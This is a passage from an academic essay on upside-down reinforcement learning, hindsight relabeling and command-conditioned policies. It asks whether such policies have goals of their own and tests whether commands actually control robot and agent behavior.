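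This happens because the trials from both commands go into one pool. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues show in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that the problem is general. Each round of these methods amounts to two steps. The first merges the policies for all the commands into one policy that ignores commands. The second improves on the merged policy by making each action more or less likely according to how well it leads to the commanded outcome. The result is never worse than the merged policy, but merging can lose more than the second step gains.

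In one illustration with a single state and two tasks, a round of training makes the policies about 13 percent worse. In some environments, every further round provably makes the policy worse at one of its tasks. Larger networks and more data would not prevent this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited network capacity and data.

Merging does no harm if different commands take the agent through different states, because then there is nothing to merge. If different commands call for similar actions, merging can even help by pooling their data. It does harm when commands call for different actions in the same state, and rare commands suffer most. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a policy on a small navigation task with two goals, commanding one nine times as often as the other. The policy learned nearly optimal routes to the common goal but not to the rare one. Something similar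 happens in the two-action example if four commands in five are "win". The policy ends up taking $a$ 98 percent of the time under "win" but also 44 percent of the time under "lose", so it loses on command only 55 percent of the time, although it could reach 90 percent.

Eysenbach and colleagues undo the merging by training a second network to imitate the pooled actions without a command as input. They divide the command-conditioned probabilities by this network's probabilities, then multiply the result by the previous policy's probabilities for the same command. In the two-action example, the probability of $a$ under "win" rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.99, even when the designers issue both commands equally often, and under "lose" it falls toward zero. For longer tasks, their proof that the method approaches the best policies also requires the program to discard a relabeled trajectory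 if the policy for the new command would have been much more or less likely to produce it than the policy that did. They found this step unnecessary in practice and left it out of their main experiments.

They compared the remedy with GCSL on the five tasks that Ghosh and colleagues used. The median improvement was only 3 percent on the original tasks, but it was 149 percent when they made some actions much more common than others in the data, and 62 percent when they did the same with goals. They suspect that the standard tasks are easy by accident, because their data are spread almost evenly over actions and goals.

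Eysenbach and colleagues also explain why issuing only one command works. It removes the averaging step, which makes the method equivalent to an older kind of reinforcement learning in which a system imitates its own actions in proportion to the reward that followed. That method provably reaches the best policy if every update is exact. Srivastava and colleagues come fairly close to issuing a single command, because their exploratory commands always specify returns at or above the average of the best episodes. So there is good reason to say that their UDRL agents were selected for high returns, and less reason to say that they were selected for doing what any given command says.

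### The role of chance

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that the problem affects a wide class of environments. Repeated relabeling cannot converge to the best policies if, in some state, two goals are one step away, no action is best for both, and every action has some chance of reaching either.

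The two-action example shows why. For the policy to take $a$ with probability 0.99 under "win", the odds must be 99 to 1. Training multiplies the pooled odds by only 9, so the pool must already favor $a$ by 11 to 1. For the policy to also take $b$ with probability 0.99 under "lose", the same pool would have to favor $b$ by 11 to 1, which is impossible if it favors $a$.

Their demonstration uses two actions and two equally common goals, and each action leads to its own goal with probability $\alpha$. A single round brings the probability of choosing the right action to exactly $\alpha$, whether the policy starts out as the best one or a random one, and it stays there. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the best policy reaches its goals 60 percent of the time at first and 52 percent after one round. In their simulation with 10,000 trajectories per round, nothing changed after the first round apart from small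 sampling errors.

The difficulty disappears when outcomes involve no chance. If $a$ always wins and $b$ always loses, every recorded win began with $a$, even when episodes from different commands are pooled. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) prove that the policies are almost optimal at reaching their goals when the environment is almost deterministic, as many real tasks are. In the two-action example with equal commands, if $a$ wins 99 percent of the time and $b$ 1 percent, the policy settles at winning 98 percent of the time under "win", just short of the possible 99.

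This result holds for any fixed number of rounds. For an unlimited number, they prove it in two special cases, one with a condition on where episodes start and the other where the deterministic environment has only one best policy. They also prove it without these restrictions for a variant that mixes a little random choice into each updated policy. Farther from the deterministic case, performance can be unstable. In one random environment they give, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes the success rate jump. All of these results assume a finite environment, unlimited data and a network that fits the data perfectly.

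On Butlin's account, then, the case that iterated relabeling produces goals is strongest where chance plays little part. A loss of efficiency where chance matters more would not be decisive, because natural selection doesn't always find the best design either. A stronger objection is that the method can take a perfect policy and make it worse each round until it settles, so it is not simply promoting success slowly.

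### Whether the past should matter

Suppose someone chooses between $a$ and $b$ by tossing a coin, and records each choice and its outcome. A network trained once on those records takes $a$ with probability 0.9 under "win" and 0.1 under "lose". The loop with equal commands approaches this same policy after many rounds of its own trials. The two networks would respond identically to any new command or disturbance. If only one of them had the right history, that would seem to make no difference to how either one acts.

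The same objection applies to people. Philosophers have imagined a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. The replica would talk, walk around obstacles and reach for a glass of water when thirsty, but it would never have learned anything. Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to judge agency by what a system can do now.

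Some recent theories define agency by a system's present abilities and mechanisms. *Agency as a functional kind*, an article in *Mind & Language*, defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that a system is more of an agent the better its mechanisms are for keeping its representations consistent and its behavior unified in purpose. Engineers can supply these mechanisms through design or training, so where they came from doesn't matter.

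Butlin replies that accounts based on the moment of acting have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from a Q-learning network, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But such an account could distinguish them by what each would do over several steps. The Q-learning network gives up points to reach a better room, and AlexNet does nothing comparable. The mimic gives up points too, so on this account it belongs with the Q-learning network. Butlin thinks that would be a mistake, but his reply doesn't show that it is.

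A better argument for the view that history decides is that training could determine which of a network's choices are mistakes. Dispositions alone don't settle this, as with the person who forgets to carry digits. In the loop where the designers only ever command "win", choosing $b$ becomes rarer because $b$ usually loses, which is a reason to call the remaining choices of $b$ mistakes. The network trained on the coin tosses also chooses $b$ one time in ten under "win". But its training preserved whatever reproduced the records, and $b$ came before one recorded win in ten, so those choices are correct by the standard its history supplies.

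## The view that the goal belongs to whoever gives the command

On this view, the goal belongs to the person who gives the command, and the policy is her means of pursuing it. The policy's training may settle which of its choices are mistakes and still leave open whose goal those choices serve. Similarly, a clock that loses ten minutes a day is faulty because its owner wants to know the time. An instruction becomes an intention only if the recipient adopts it, and a command-conditioned policy has no step at which it could adopt or reject a command.

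### Taking on someone else's goal

Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, calls taking on another's goal "goal adoption". An agent $x$ adopts $y$'s goal that $p$ if $x$ comes to have the goal that $p$ because $x$ believes that $y$ has it:

$$\text{Goal-adopt}(x, y, p) = \text{R-Goal}(x,\ p,\ \text{Bel}_x(\text{Goal}(y, p))).$$

"R-Goal" means a relativized goal, one that lasts only as long as the belief it depends on. A waiter has the goal of getting a customer tea because he believes she wants it. If he learns that she has changed her mind, he drops the goal.

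The waiter also needs a motive. He may be kind, or he may want his wages, just as Adam Smith's butcher and baker supply our dinner out of self-interest. Castelfranchi treats obeying an order in the same way. Someone who adopts an order could have violated it but has some motive to obey. Castelfranchi contrasts this with goals "imposed/written from outside", which involve no choice and therefore no adoption.

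A command-conditioned policy doesn't meet this definition. The network receives a command for 200 points in 300 steps as two numbers, which don't indicate whether anybody wants the points. The network has no further goal that obeying would serve. It also cannot decline a command, since it produces action probabilities for every state and command.

Suppose the designers added an action called "refuse", which ends the episode at once with no reward. Hindsight relabeling would record refusing as a correct response to a command for 0 points in one step. A policy with an exact behavior function would therefore refuse only when refusing could fulfill the command. Under a command for 200 points, it would give refusing a probability of zero, because no recorded refusal led to 200 points.

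Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, build a classification on this difference. In their terms, an agent is an object with goals, and an autonomous agent also has motivations, such as greed or hunger, from which it generates its own goals. An agent without motivations may get all its goals from its user. For example, a cup becomes Anne's agent when she stores her tea in it. If she is using it to hold down papers and Bill wants to drink from it, the conflict is between Anne and Bill rather than within the cup. Bill is autonomous, so if Anne asks him to help her move a table, he may refuse, or agree and later drop the goal.

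A deployed policy is in the same category as the cup. If one user wants 200 points from a lander and another wants 20, the users disagree with each other, and the network responds to whichever command it receives. A person can also be in this category. In Luck and d'Inverno's example, Anne incapacitates Bill and lays him by the door to keep out the draft, so he serves her goal without having adopted it.

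Grouping a policy with a cup leaves out a lot, since a cup learns nothing. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates systems on five dimensions instead, so that one system can have more agency than another in some respects and less in others. Dung does not discuss UDRL, but his criteria can be applied to it:

| Dimension | Dung's criteria | A trained UDRL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: ascribing goals helps to predict the behavior. High: the system selects actions using separate representations of how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them. | Minimal |
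| Autonomy | Minimal: the system starts acting without a prompt. High: it also learns enough to develop goals its designer did not supply. | Learns how to act, but needs a command to start |
| Efficacy | The system affects the world without human help. | High for a robot arm, low in a simulation |
| Planning | The system has learned to respond to instrumental value, and it plans further ahead at higher levels. | Depends on training, as on Butlin's account |
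| Intentionality | The system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. | Nothing in the design provides this |

The autonomy row supports the view most clearly. Dung observes that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone prompts it, whereas an animal acts without being prompted. A UDRL policy falls between them, because a single command can set off 300 steps of activity. The last row is less decisive, because Dung presents those abilities as sufficient for acting intentionally and leaves open whether a system could act intentionally without them.

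### Where the agent ends

Whether the policy keeps a goal depends on what we count as the agent. Srivastava and colleagues used feed-forward networks, which carry no memory from one step to the next. After the user's first command, the surrounding program keeps the command up to date. If the user asks for 200 points in 300 steps and the lander has earned 120 by step 100, the network receives a command for 80 points in 200 steps, just as if a user had asked for that. Replacing the network with a fresh copy at every step would change nothing, but erasing the remaining points and steps stored in the program would end the pursuit of 200 points.

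If the agent is only the network, it gets a new goal at every step, but if it also includes the program, it holds one goal throughout the run. Andy Clark and David Chalmers drew a similarly wide boundary around the mind in 1998. They described Otto, a man with memory loss who writes the address of a museum in his notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because it serves the same function as memory does for other people.

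The stored command plays a similar role for the policy. But Otto accepted the address as true and wrote it down himself, while the user writes the policy's first command and the program subtracts from it regardless of its value. Extending the agent's boundary again to include the user would bring the source of the goal inside the agent. The agent would then be a person using a tool, which is how this view already describes the situation.

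Even with the program included, most of what turns a goal into an intention is still missing. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, describes an intention as the last stage in processing a goal. By then the agent has judged that the goal is possible and won't come about by itself, chosen it over competing goals, made it consistent with her other intentions, and committed to it. The nearest thing to these steps in UDRL is the cap on the desired return, which lowers an excessive command instead of rejecting it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that where chance plays a larger part, designers would need an additional way to assess whether a command is feasible.

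Yet Castelfranchi's theory doesn't support the stronger claim that an unadopted command isn't a goal of the system at all. His 2011 list of where goals come from includes goals built in by evolution or a designer and goals imposed by someone else, alongside adopted ones. A system with only imposed goals lacks motivational autonomy, which is having goals of one's own, but it may still have executive autonomy, which concerns how to carry out a goal. A UDRL policy has some executive autonomy, since a user who asks for 200 points doesn't specify which engine to fire.

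Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, adds that an agent controls its own goals only if it adopts other people's goals solely out of self-interest, so that others can influence it only indirectly. The user of a policy can influence the policy directly by typing a number.

### Commands the system sets for itself

For most of UDRL's training, though, the program draws its own commands from a range based on its best episodes, with no user involved. In the earlier example, with a range of 180 to 200 points, the next command might be for 187, a number that no person chose. Srivastava and colleagues also used the lower end of this range, here 180, for their standard evaluation commands.

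van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, offer a way to judge whether such a goal is the system's own. They take an agent to be something that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores. A rover may be self-driven, in that it keeps going without human feedback. An agent's behavior must also be authentic, which for them means that it goes back to what this individual system has experienced and learned. On their model, an agent's history influences its actions and goals, and these in turn change its history.

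UDRL partly fits this description while it is training. Good episodes raise the average that determines the next commands, and those commands produce new episodes. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, its experience no longer affects its commands or how it responds to them.

The designers wrote the rule for choosing commands, but that objection isn't decisive, because nobody chooses to feel hunger either, and Luck and d'Inverno allow an autonomous agent's motivations to be innate. A better objection is that the rule doesn't involve comparing goals. Luck and d'Inverno's autonomous agent estimates how far each set of its possible goals would satisfy its motivations, given the goals it already has, and adopts the best set. It discards goals by a similar calculation. The UDRL rule has one built-in preference, for high returns, and draws a number at random from a range. As O'Brien argued,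 chance doesn't give a system the control that its designer's choices left out.

Other systems choose more of their own goals. Schmidhuber compares UDRL with PowerPlay, his 2011 framework, which selects its own new tasks and can order them by how much computation it would take to add their solutions to those it has already learned. Hindsight relabeling finds commands that fit past events, whereas PowerPlay can also set goals that require it to collect new data. Cédric Colas and colleagues call systems "autotelic" if they generate their own goals and learn to achieve them.

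An autotelic system may contain the same kind of goal-conditioned network that a user could command directly, but the system produces the goals itself. If such a system has its own goals, they belong to the system as a whole, and a designer could make a commanded policy part of an agent that has its own goals without changing the network's parameters. The objection therefore applies more to one way of using these policies than to the policies themselves.

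### Keeping a goal and dropping it

An agent who has made a goal her own also needs to keep it and know when to give it up. In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined a persistent goal as one that the agent believes is not yet achieved and keeps until she believes it has been achieved or never will be. They also described a weaker kind, which the agent may drop when her reason for it disappears. The waiter's goal is of this weaker kind, because he gives it up when the customer no longer wants tea.

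The UDRL program doesn't drop commands on either of the first two grounds. If the agent earns the points early, the command falls to 0 for the remaining steps, and 0 is another command for the network to follow. Now suppose each step of a task gives at most 10 points, and the command is for 150 more points with five steps left. The agent can earn at most 50 more points, but the program keeps issuing the impossible command. The cap doesn't prevent this, because 150 is well below the most points a whole episode can give.

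A command disappears as soon as the user enters another one. This alone needn't rule out the goal being the policy's own, because the waiter also stops when his customer changes her mind. But he stops because he has learned something about what she wants, whereas a new command would replace the old one even if it had been entered by accident.

Engineers have built software that manages its goals more flexibly. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* concerns programs with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which can suspend a goal, resume it later, abort it or drop it at any time. Programmers specify these goals in advance, so a system can have points at which it reconsiders a goal even if the goal came from outside.

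The test for persistence suggested earlier was to withdraw the command partway through a run. This is hard to do with a feed-forward policy, because setting both command inputs to zero gives the network another command, to earn 0 points in 0 steps. Schmidhuber's recurrent variant makes the test possible because it receives the command once and has to remember it. The command might be to earn a certain amount of reward per unit of time. A separate marker input is 1 when the network should obey the current command inputs and 0 when it should ignore them, so the network can learn to follow the last marked command for the rest of the trial.

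If the network has a memory that holds the command, the goal persists because of a state inside the network, and swapping in a fresh copy would lose the goal. This answers the objection that only the program keeps the goal. Srivastava and colleagues' experiments don't show how well this would work, since their networks had no such memory. A new marked command would also still replace the old one without any reason for the change.

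Schmidhuber's main recurrent design preserves less. Before the network acts, the program runs it through the recorded history with the past commands rewritten to match what happened, so the network always acts "as if its life so far has been perfect". If it was told to earn 200 points and earned 150, the command in the rewritten history is to earn 150, and the network has no unmet command to return to. A person, by contrast, can try again on Tuesday to do what she intended to do on Monday.

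Philosophers disagree about whether choosing one step at a time could ever amount to having a long-range intention. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference paper, considers someone with a costly task to do before Friday. She can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, at a growing risk that something will prevent it. People can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it. The paper examines three explanations from reinforcement learning:

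- Her choice shows that the task wasn't really costly compared with the alternatives.
- She takes the rising risk into account and adopts a higher-level policy for controlling her choices.
- She simulates acting early and links the steps into a single unit.

The paper rejects all three. In these models an agent only decides what to do next, and memory informs that decision. Following Bratman, the paper argues that memory must also preserve the intention itself against passing temptations.

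*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, from the same conference, instead draws on reinforcement learning to argue against Bratman. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. An agent that plans this way evaluates ends and means together, rather than first forming an intention, stopping deliberation and then starting to plan.

Both papers are about agents that have a model of their environment, and a UDRL policy has no such model. Still, the policy is an extreme case of choosing only the next action. The system doesn't reevaluate its command at each step, and in that respect the command resembles Bratman's intentions. But no part of the system could reconsider the command, so there is no temptation to resist.

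In the Friday case, the commitment would have to come from the person who gives the command. Suppose that in the training records, the earlier policy did the task on Monday in one week out of ten and always succeeded. In the other nine weeks it waited until Thursday and succeeded 80 percent of the time. Given a command to finish by Friday, an exact behavior function starts on Monday with probability $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8)$, or about 0.12, so the policy usually puts the task off even though the command lasts all week. A command to finish within one day would make it start on Monday every time, but then the person who set the shorter deadline, rather than the policy, would have resisted the temptation to delay.

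### A policy with no command

If a goal belongs to whoever gives the command, it is unclear whose goal a policy pursues when nobody gives one. For example, Schmidhuber's smaller network learns to copy successful behavior without any command input. It pursues high reward whenever it runs, and no user can redirect it. One might say that the goal has become the network's own.

But running without commands doesn't show that the small network has a goal of its own, since a wind-up toy does the same. The network runs this way because it no longer has a command input, and its designers decided which trials counted as successes worth copying. Castelfranchi's 2022 paper distinguishes goals from functions, which an agent need not represent. A goal is a representation that the agent compares with the world, and a mismatch prompts it to look for an action. By this definition, high reward is the function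 of the small network's behavior and no longer its goal, unless training happened to produce a representation of the outcome inside the network.

Human habits lose their goals in a similar way. In Castelfranchi's example, a learner driver decides to stop at a red light, and years later she stops automatically, without the original purpose being active. If an ambulance sounds its siren behind her at the light, she has to decide deliberately again. The small network can't do this by itself. However, Schmidhuber models the compression on his 1991 system, in which a student network keeps learning from a teacher network that is still learning too. A system that kept both networks and returned control to the larger one when the usual response no longer fit would be more like the driver.

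### Acting on orders

An obvious reply to this view is that employees and soldiers intentionally pursue goals that others set. A nurse who gives an injection on a doctor's orders intends to give it, and the doctor intends her to give it, so a goal can belong to two agents at once. Even if the user owns the goal of scoring 200 points, the policy may have that goal too.

Castelfranchi can accept all of this. He says that duties are not desires and come from outside the agent, but can still lead to intentions. The nurse has adopted the doctor's goal. She has motives for following the order, and she would refuse if she saw that the dose was lethal. The network, by contrast, processes a command that would make the lander crash in the same way as any other pair of numbers.

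The soldier is a harder case. After enough drill he halts on command before he has time to think, yet we would normally say that he halted intentionally. If so, an intentional action doesn't require a chance to refuse at that moment. A defender of the view can answer that the soldier still has the general ability to refuse, and would keep running if ordered to halt while crossing a road in front of a truck.

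Designers could imitate this ability in a policy with a few lines of code that reject any command for fewer than 100 points before it reaches the network. The system would then refuse some of its users' commands, but only because its designers had already instructed it to. To refuse as the soldier does, the system would need a goal of its own that the command threatened, as the order to halt threatens his life.

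## Whether the command really controls the behavior

The question of whose goal a command expresses arises only if the command affects what the policy does. A lander that always scores 200 points fulfills a command for 200 points, but it would have scored 200 under any other command too. Finding out whether a policy follows its commands requires giving it different ones and checking whether its behavior changes accordingly.

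One can test whether the command controls a policy's behavior by keeping the situation fixed and changing the command. If the behavior changes to fit the new command, the command controls it. If the behavior stays the same, the situation alone was enough to predict the action, and the policy's earlier successes were not evidence that the command controlled it.

### One lander, many commands

Because their training procedure favors high returns, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether their agents respond to the desired return or simply learn one policy that earns the highest return seen in training. They gave a trained LunarLander agent a range of starting commands and ran 100 episodes for each. The correlation between the desired return and the average return achieved was about 0.98. Most of the later training had used episodes with returns close to the maximum, so the agent must have retained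 what it learned earlier about achieving lower ones.

A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, not whether they are equal. An agent that always collected exactly half the points in its command would have a correlation of 1. The result therefore rules out a single fixed policy for this agent, but it is weaker evidence that the agent collects the commanded amount.

Some agents did not produce very low returns when commanded to. Srivastava and colleagues show two agents trained on a version of LunarLander in which all the reward arrives at the last step. The two differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance events in training. One agent's returns followed its commands, while the other scored above 200 for most commands and did worse only when the desired return was very low. Knowing the training method is therefore not enough to tell whether the command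 controls a particular network, so each trained network needs its own test.

The environment can also limit what swapping the command reveals. In the video game TakeCover, the agent dodges fireballs and earns a point for every step it survives. Returns below 200 are impossible, and high averages become harder to reach as more monsters appear. Higher commands made the returns more variable but did not raise the average.

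### A measure of control

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, turn the swap into a number that they call goal sensitivity. It is the average gain from giving the policy the right goal instead of a randomly chosen one:

$$\mathcal{C}(s, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[J(s, g, \pi_g)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{g, g'}\left[J(s, g, \pi_{g'})\right].$$

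Here $J(s, g, \pi_{g'})$ is how well the policy does at goal $g$ when its command is $g'$. If a robot facing two doors opens the commanded one 80 percent of the time, the first term is 0.8. With a random command, it opens the goal door half the time, so the second term is 0.5 and the sensitivity is 0.3. A robot that always opens the left door scores 0, and one that always opens the commanded door scores 0.5. A robot that always opens the other door scores −0.5, so the measure distinguishes obeying a command from only responding to it.

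For goals that the agent must reach at an exact time, Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the average success rate equals the sensitivity plus $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of possible goals. Success therefore measures control if a test gives every command equally often in the same state. In such a test, the robot that always goes left succeeds at most half the time. Success is a misleading measure of control when a test pairs each situation with only one command.

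A generous time limit can have the same effect. A robot that tours every room in a building within the hour will reach whichever room the user names, but its sensitivity is zero because it would have made the same tour for any other room.

### Why obedience had to be built in

A network that receives the command and the observation side by side can predict the recorded actions well while giving the command very little weight. Srivastava and colleagues note that this is easiest early in training, when the agent's experience is less varied.

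A network gains less from using the command when most of the training data has similar returns. Suppose that in some state, action $a$ always preceded a high return and action $b$ always preceded a low one. If half the recorded segments have high returns, a network that ignores the command can do no better than give each action a probability of one half. Its average prediction error, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the recorded action, is then 0.69. Using the command would reduce the error to 0. If 95 percent of the segments have high returns, the error from ignoring the command is only 0.20, and at 99 percent it is 0.06.

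Keeping only the best trajectories moves the data in this direction. On LunarLander, Srivastava and colleagues' buffer held the 600 best episodes, and each round of training added 20. Once the agent lands reliably, good episodes can displace all the poor ones in as few as 30 rounds. After that, the buffer has no examples that would correct the network's response to a command for 20 points, and further training on high returns can overwrite what it had learned about such commands.

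Their remedy for the neglected input was to make the command multiply the observation instead of sitting beside it. They used two kinds of layer. In a gated layer, with observation $o$ and command $c$, the output is

$$y = f(Vo + q) \odot \sigma(Uc + p).$$

The layer computes a list of features from the observation and a list of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, from the command. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a gate near 0 suppresses a feature and a gate near 1 lets it through. For instance, a feature indicating that the lander is drifting left might pass at full strength under one command and be suppressed under another.

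A bilinear layer goes further by computing the weights themselves from the command:

$$y = f\big(W(c)\,o + b(c)\big).$$

Each command then effectively has its own version of the layer. Neither design guarantees that the agent will follow the command, since training could still leave the gates or weights almost the same for every command. The agent that scored above 200 for every command within a wide range had a gated layer.

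Researchers can also check how much a policy uses its command by replacing the neural network with a model that is easier to inspect. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024), Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues tried this with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree sorts an input by a series of threshold questions, such as whether the desired return is above 150. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, a forest averaged 188 out of a possible 200 points, and a neural network averaged almost exactly 200.

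The trees also provide importance scores, which measure how much the questions about an input improve the predictions. Among the state features, the pole's angular velocity ranked highest on CartPole and the spacecraft's height on LunarLander. But Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues rank only state features in their discussion, so it does not establish how important the desired return and horizon were.

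Their performance tests do not answer the question either, because each trained policy received only one command per task. On CartPole, the command was for 200 points in 200 steps. This is the maximum score, so a policy that ignored the command and just balanced the pole would also achieve it. On LunarLander, a forest commanded to score 57 points averaged −55. It missed the target, but without a second command we can't tell whether it was responding to the first.

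### More than, less than, exactly

In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents on commands that combine a relation ("less than", "exactly" or "more than") with a number. In their simpler experiment, the agent chooses among six levers numbered 1 to 6, and each lever always gives a reward equal to its number. The training program produces the labels by comparing pairs of recorded episodes.

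Changing only the relation in the command changed the agents' choices. With a command for exactly 4, they strongly favored lever 4. With "less than 4" they mostly chose lever 3, and with "more than 4" mostly lever 6. This version of the swap test is demanding because the number stayed the same and the agents learned what "less than" means entirely from relabeling, having received only "more than" commands while collecting their data.

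Levers 1 and 2 also give rewards below 4, so the command does not explain why the agents preferred lever 3. Ashley and colleagues suspect that the small buffer caused this preference, because it held only 100 episodes and gradually filled with high-reward ones. On CartPole, where they used an unlimited buffer, "more than" commands produced returns only slightly above the commanded number, and "less than" commands produced returns far below it. In both experiments, the command determined which returns were acceptable, while the distribution of training examples probably influenced which of those returns the agent obtained.

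### Transformers with a target return

Changing the target return has worked less well for transformers. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tests several variants of Decision Transformer on simulated walking and running robots, raising the target in steps of 100 points and running 30 episodes at each target. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, changing the target made almost no difference.

The results measure the size of the errors but not the share of commands that the models ignored. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Decision Transformer's root-mean-square error between target and achieved scores averaged 21 points over nine datasets and was 29 on one of the HalfCheetah datasets. For comparison, a policy that scored 50 whatever its target would have an error of about 29 if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

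QT, a variant whose training also favors actions with high estimated value, scored higher than Decision Transformer but followed its commands less closely. Its total score across the nine datasets was 809, compared with 685 for Decision Transformer. But its average error was 34 points, because this training pushes the policy toward high returns even when the target is low.

The paper's remedy, Q-Align DT, builds a version of the swap test into training. It shifts the target return by a random amount and penalizes the network if the estimated value of its action moves in the opposite direction. The average error fell to 9 points and the total score rose to 857. On HalfCheetah, higher targets now made the robot run faster. The improvement depends on a learned value function, which UDRL was designed to avoid.

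Architecture also affected the error. On one group of datasets, removing a small layer that may help spread the target's influence through the network raised the error from 9 to 14 points but barely changed the best scores.

### Robots that do what the scene suggests

The clearest cases of ignored commands come from robots that take instructions in words. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a sentence such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs movements. These models are command-conditioned policies, but they usually learn from demonstrations that people have labeled by task, not from hindsight relabeling.

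In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another visible object within reach. They tested two vision-language-action models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, and two models that also learn to predict future images, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot made a committed approach to each object.

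| Setting | Model | Old target | Newly requested target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 86.5 | 13.0 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 1.3 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 98.3 | 0.5 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 1.8 |
| Real robot | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 80.8 | 10.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2 | 4.2 |

All four models had completed at least 98 percent of the simulated tasks with their original instructions, so they would have appeared almost perfect at following instructions in a standard evaluation.

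Robot datasets often pair a scene with a single task, so a model can learn what to do from the picture alone. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for the same kind of model with instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given a string of random letters as its instruction still reached for the salad dressing and moved it toward the basket.

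The formula for the behavior function explains why training doesn't correct this. If only one instruction $g$ ever occurs with scene $s$, then

$$P(a \mid s, g) = P(a \mid s),$$

and a policy that ignores the instruction fits the data perfectly. The data contain no correct action for any other instruction in that scene. Hindsight relabeling can avoid the problem, but only if the recorded behavior varies enough for the same state to lead to different outcomes.

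A policy can fail to follow an instruction and still be affected by it. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success at the original tasks fell from 98 to 65 percent, and in another group of tasks, where one scene serves for several goals, it fell from 98 to 12 percent. They could also tell from the models' internal activity which object the new instruction named. The models had therefore encoded the new instruction, and it changed their movements but didn't direct them to the right object.

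Other experiments also find that instructions affect behavior unevenly. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to empty instructions and to words for directions, but little to rephrased instructions or to instructions naming objects that weren't there. Users would want a model to ignore rephrasing, but the weak reaction to instructions naming absent objects is harder to justify.

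Instructions have more influence when the scene does not determine the task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that in such scenes, altered instructions made the robot perform other behaviors from its training, though not always the one requested. The model's internal state predicted the task it would perform in 34 of 45 cases, while the wording of the instruction predicted it in only 22.

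*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in tests that changed the requested object but kept the scene fixed. Three of the six models went where the scene's original task would have taken them. The other three, $\pi_{0.5}$ and two related models, mostly went where the newly requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else.

This result for $\pi_{0.5}$ seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the model usually approached the old target. This may be because the old target sometimes stood where the new one had been in training, so going there would count as approaching the old target. The two teams may also have used differently trained versions of the model.

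If Zhang and colleagues are right, the instruction controls these three models much as a button controls a jukebox. Pressing a different button plays a different record, so the jukebox passes the swap test, but it plays the requested record only if each record is in its usual slot. The test therefore shows that the command selects the behavior, but not whether the policy is pursuing the outcome or running a familiar routine. Finding that out requires changing the environment.

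*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as where to grasp an object. Adding instructions about how to do the task while the robot was working generally did not improve its success and often greatly reduced it. The paper suggests that language may serve mainly to identify the task, which supports the comparison with a jukebox.

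### Asking for more than was ever achieved

During training, some of UDRL's exploratory commands call for more than the agent has ever achieved, and the successful attempts become new training examples. Once the policy is frozen, it can no longer learn from such attempts, so whether it can follow these commands depends on how the network happens to generalize from its training.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the training objective does not constrain what a policy does when the desired return is far above any in the data. Policies sometimes extrapolate successfully, as when an agent commanded to produce a record ball speed hits the ball harder than ever before. But if a lander's best scores came from quick descents, a network commanded to double the best score might continue that pattern and descend so fast that it crashes.

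Experiments on fixed datasets suggest that moderately high target returns are safer than extreme ones. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) describes a method that learns which target return to set, with an adjustable level of optimism. Raising this level improved performance at first, but at the most extreme setting, one version of the method stopped improving and the other could get worse.

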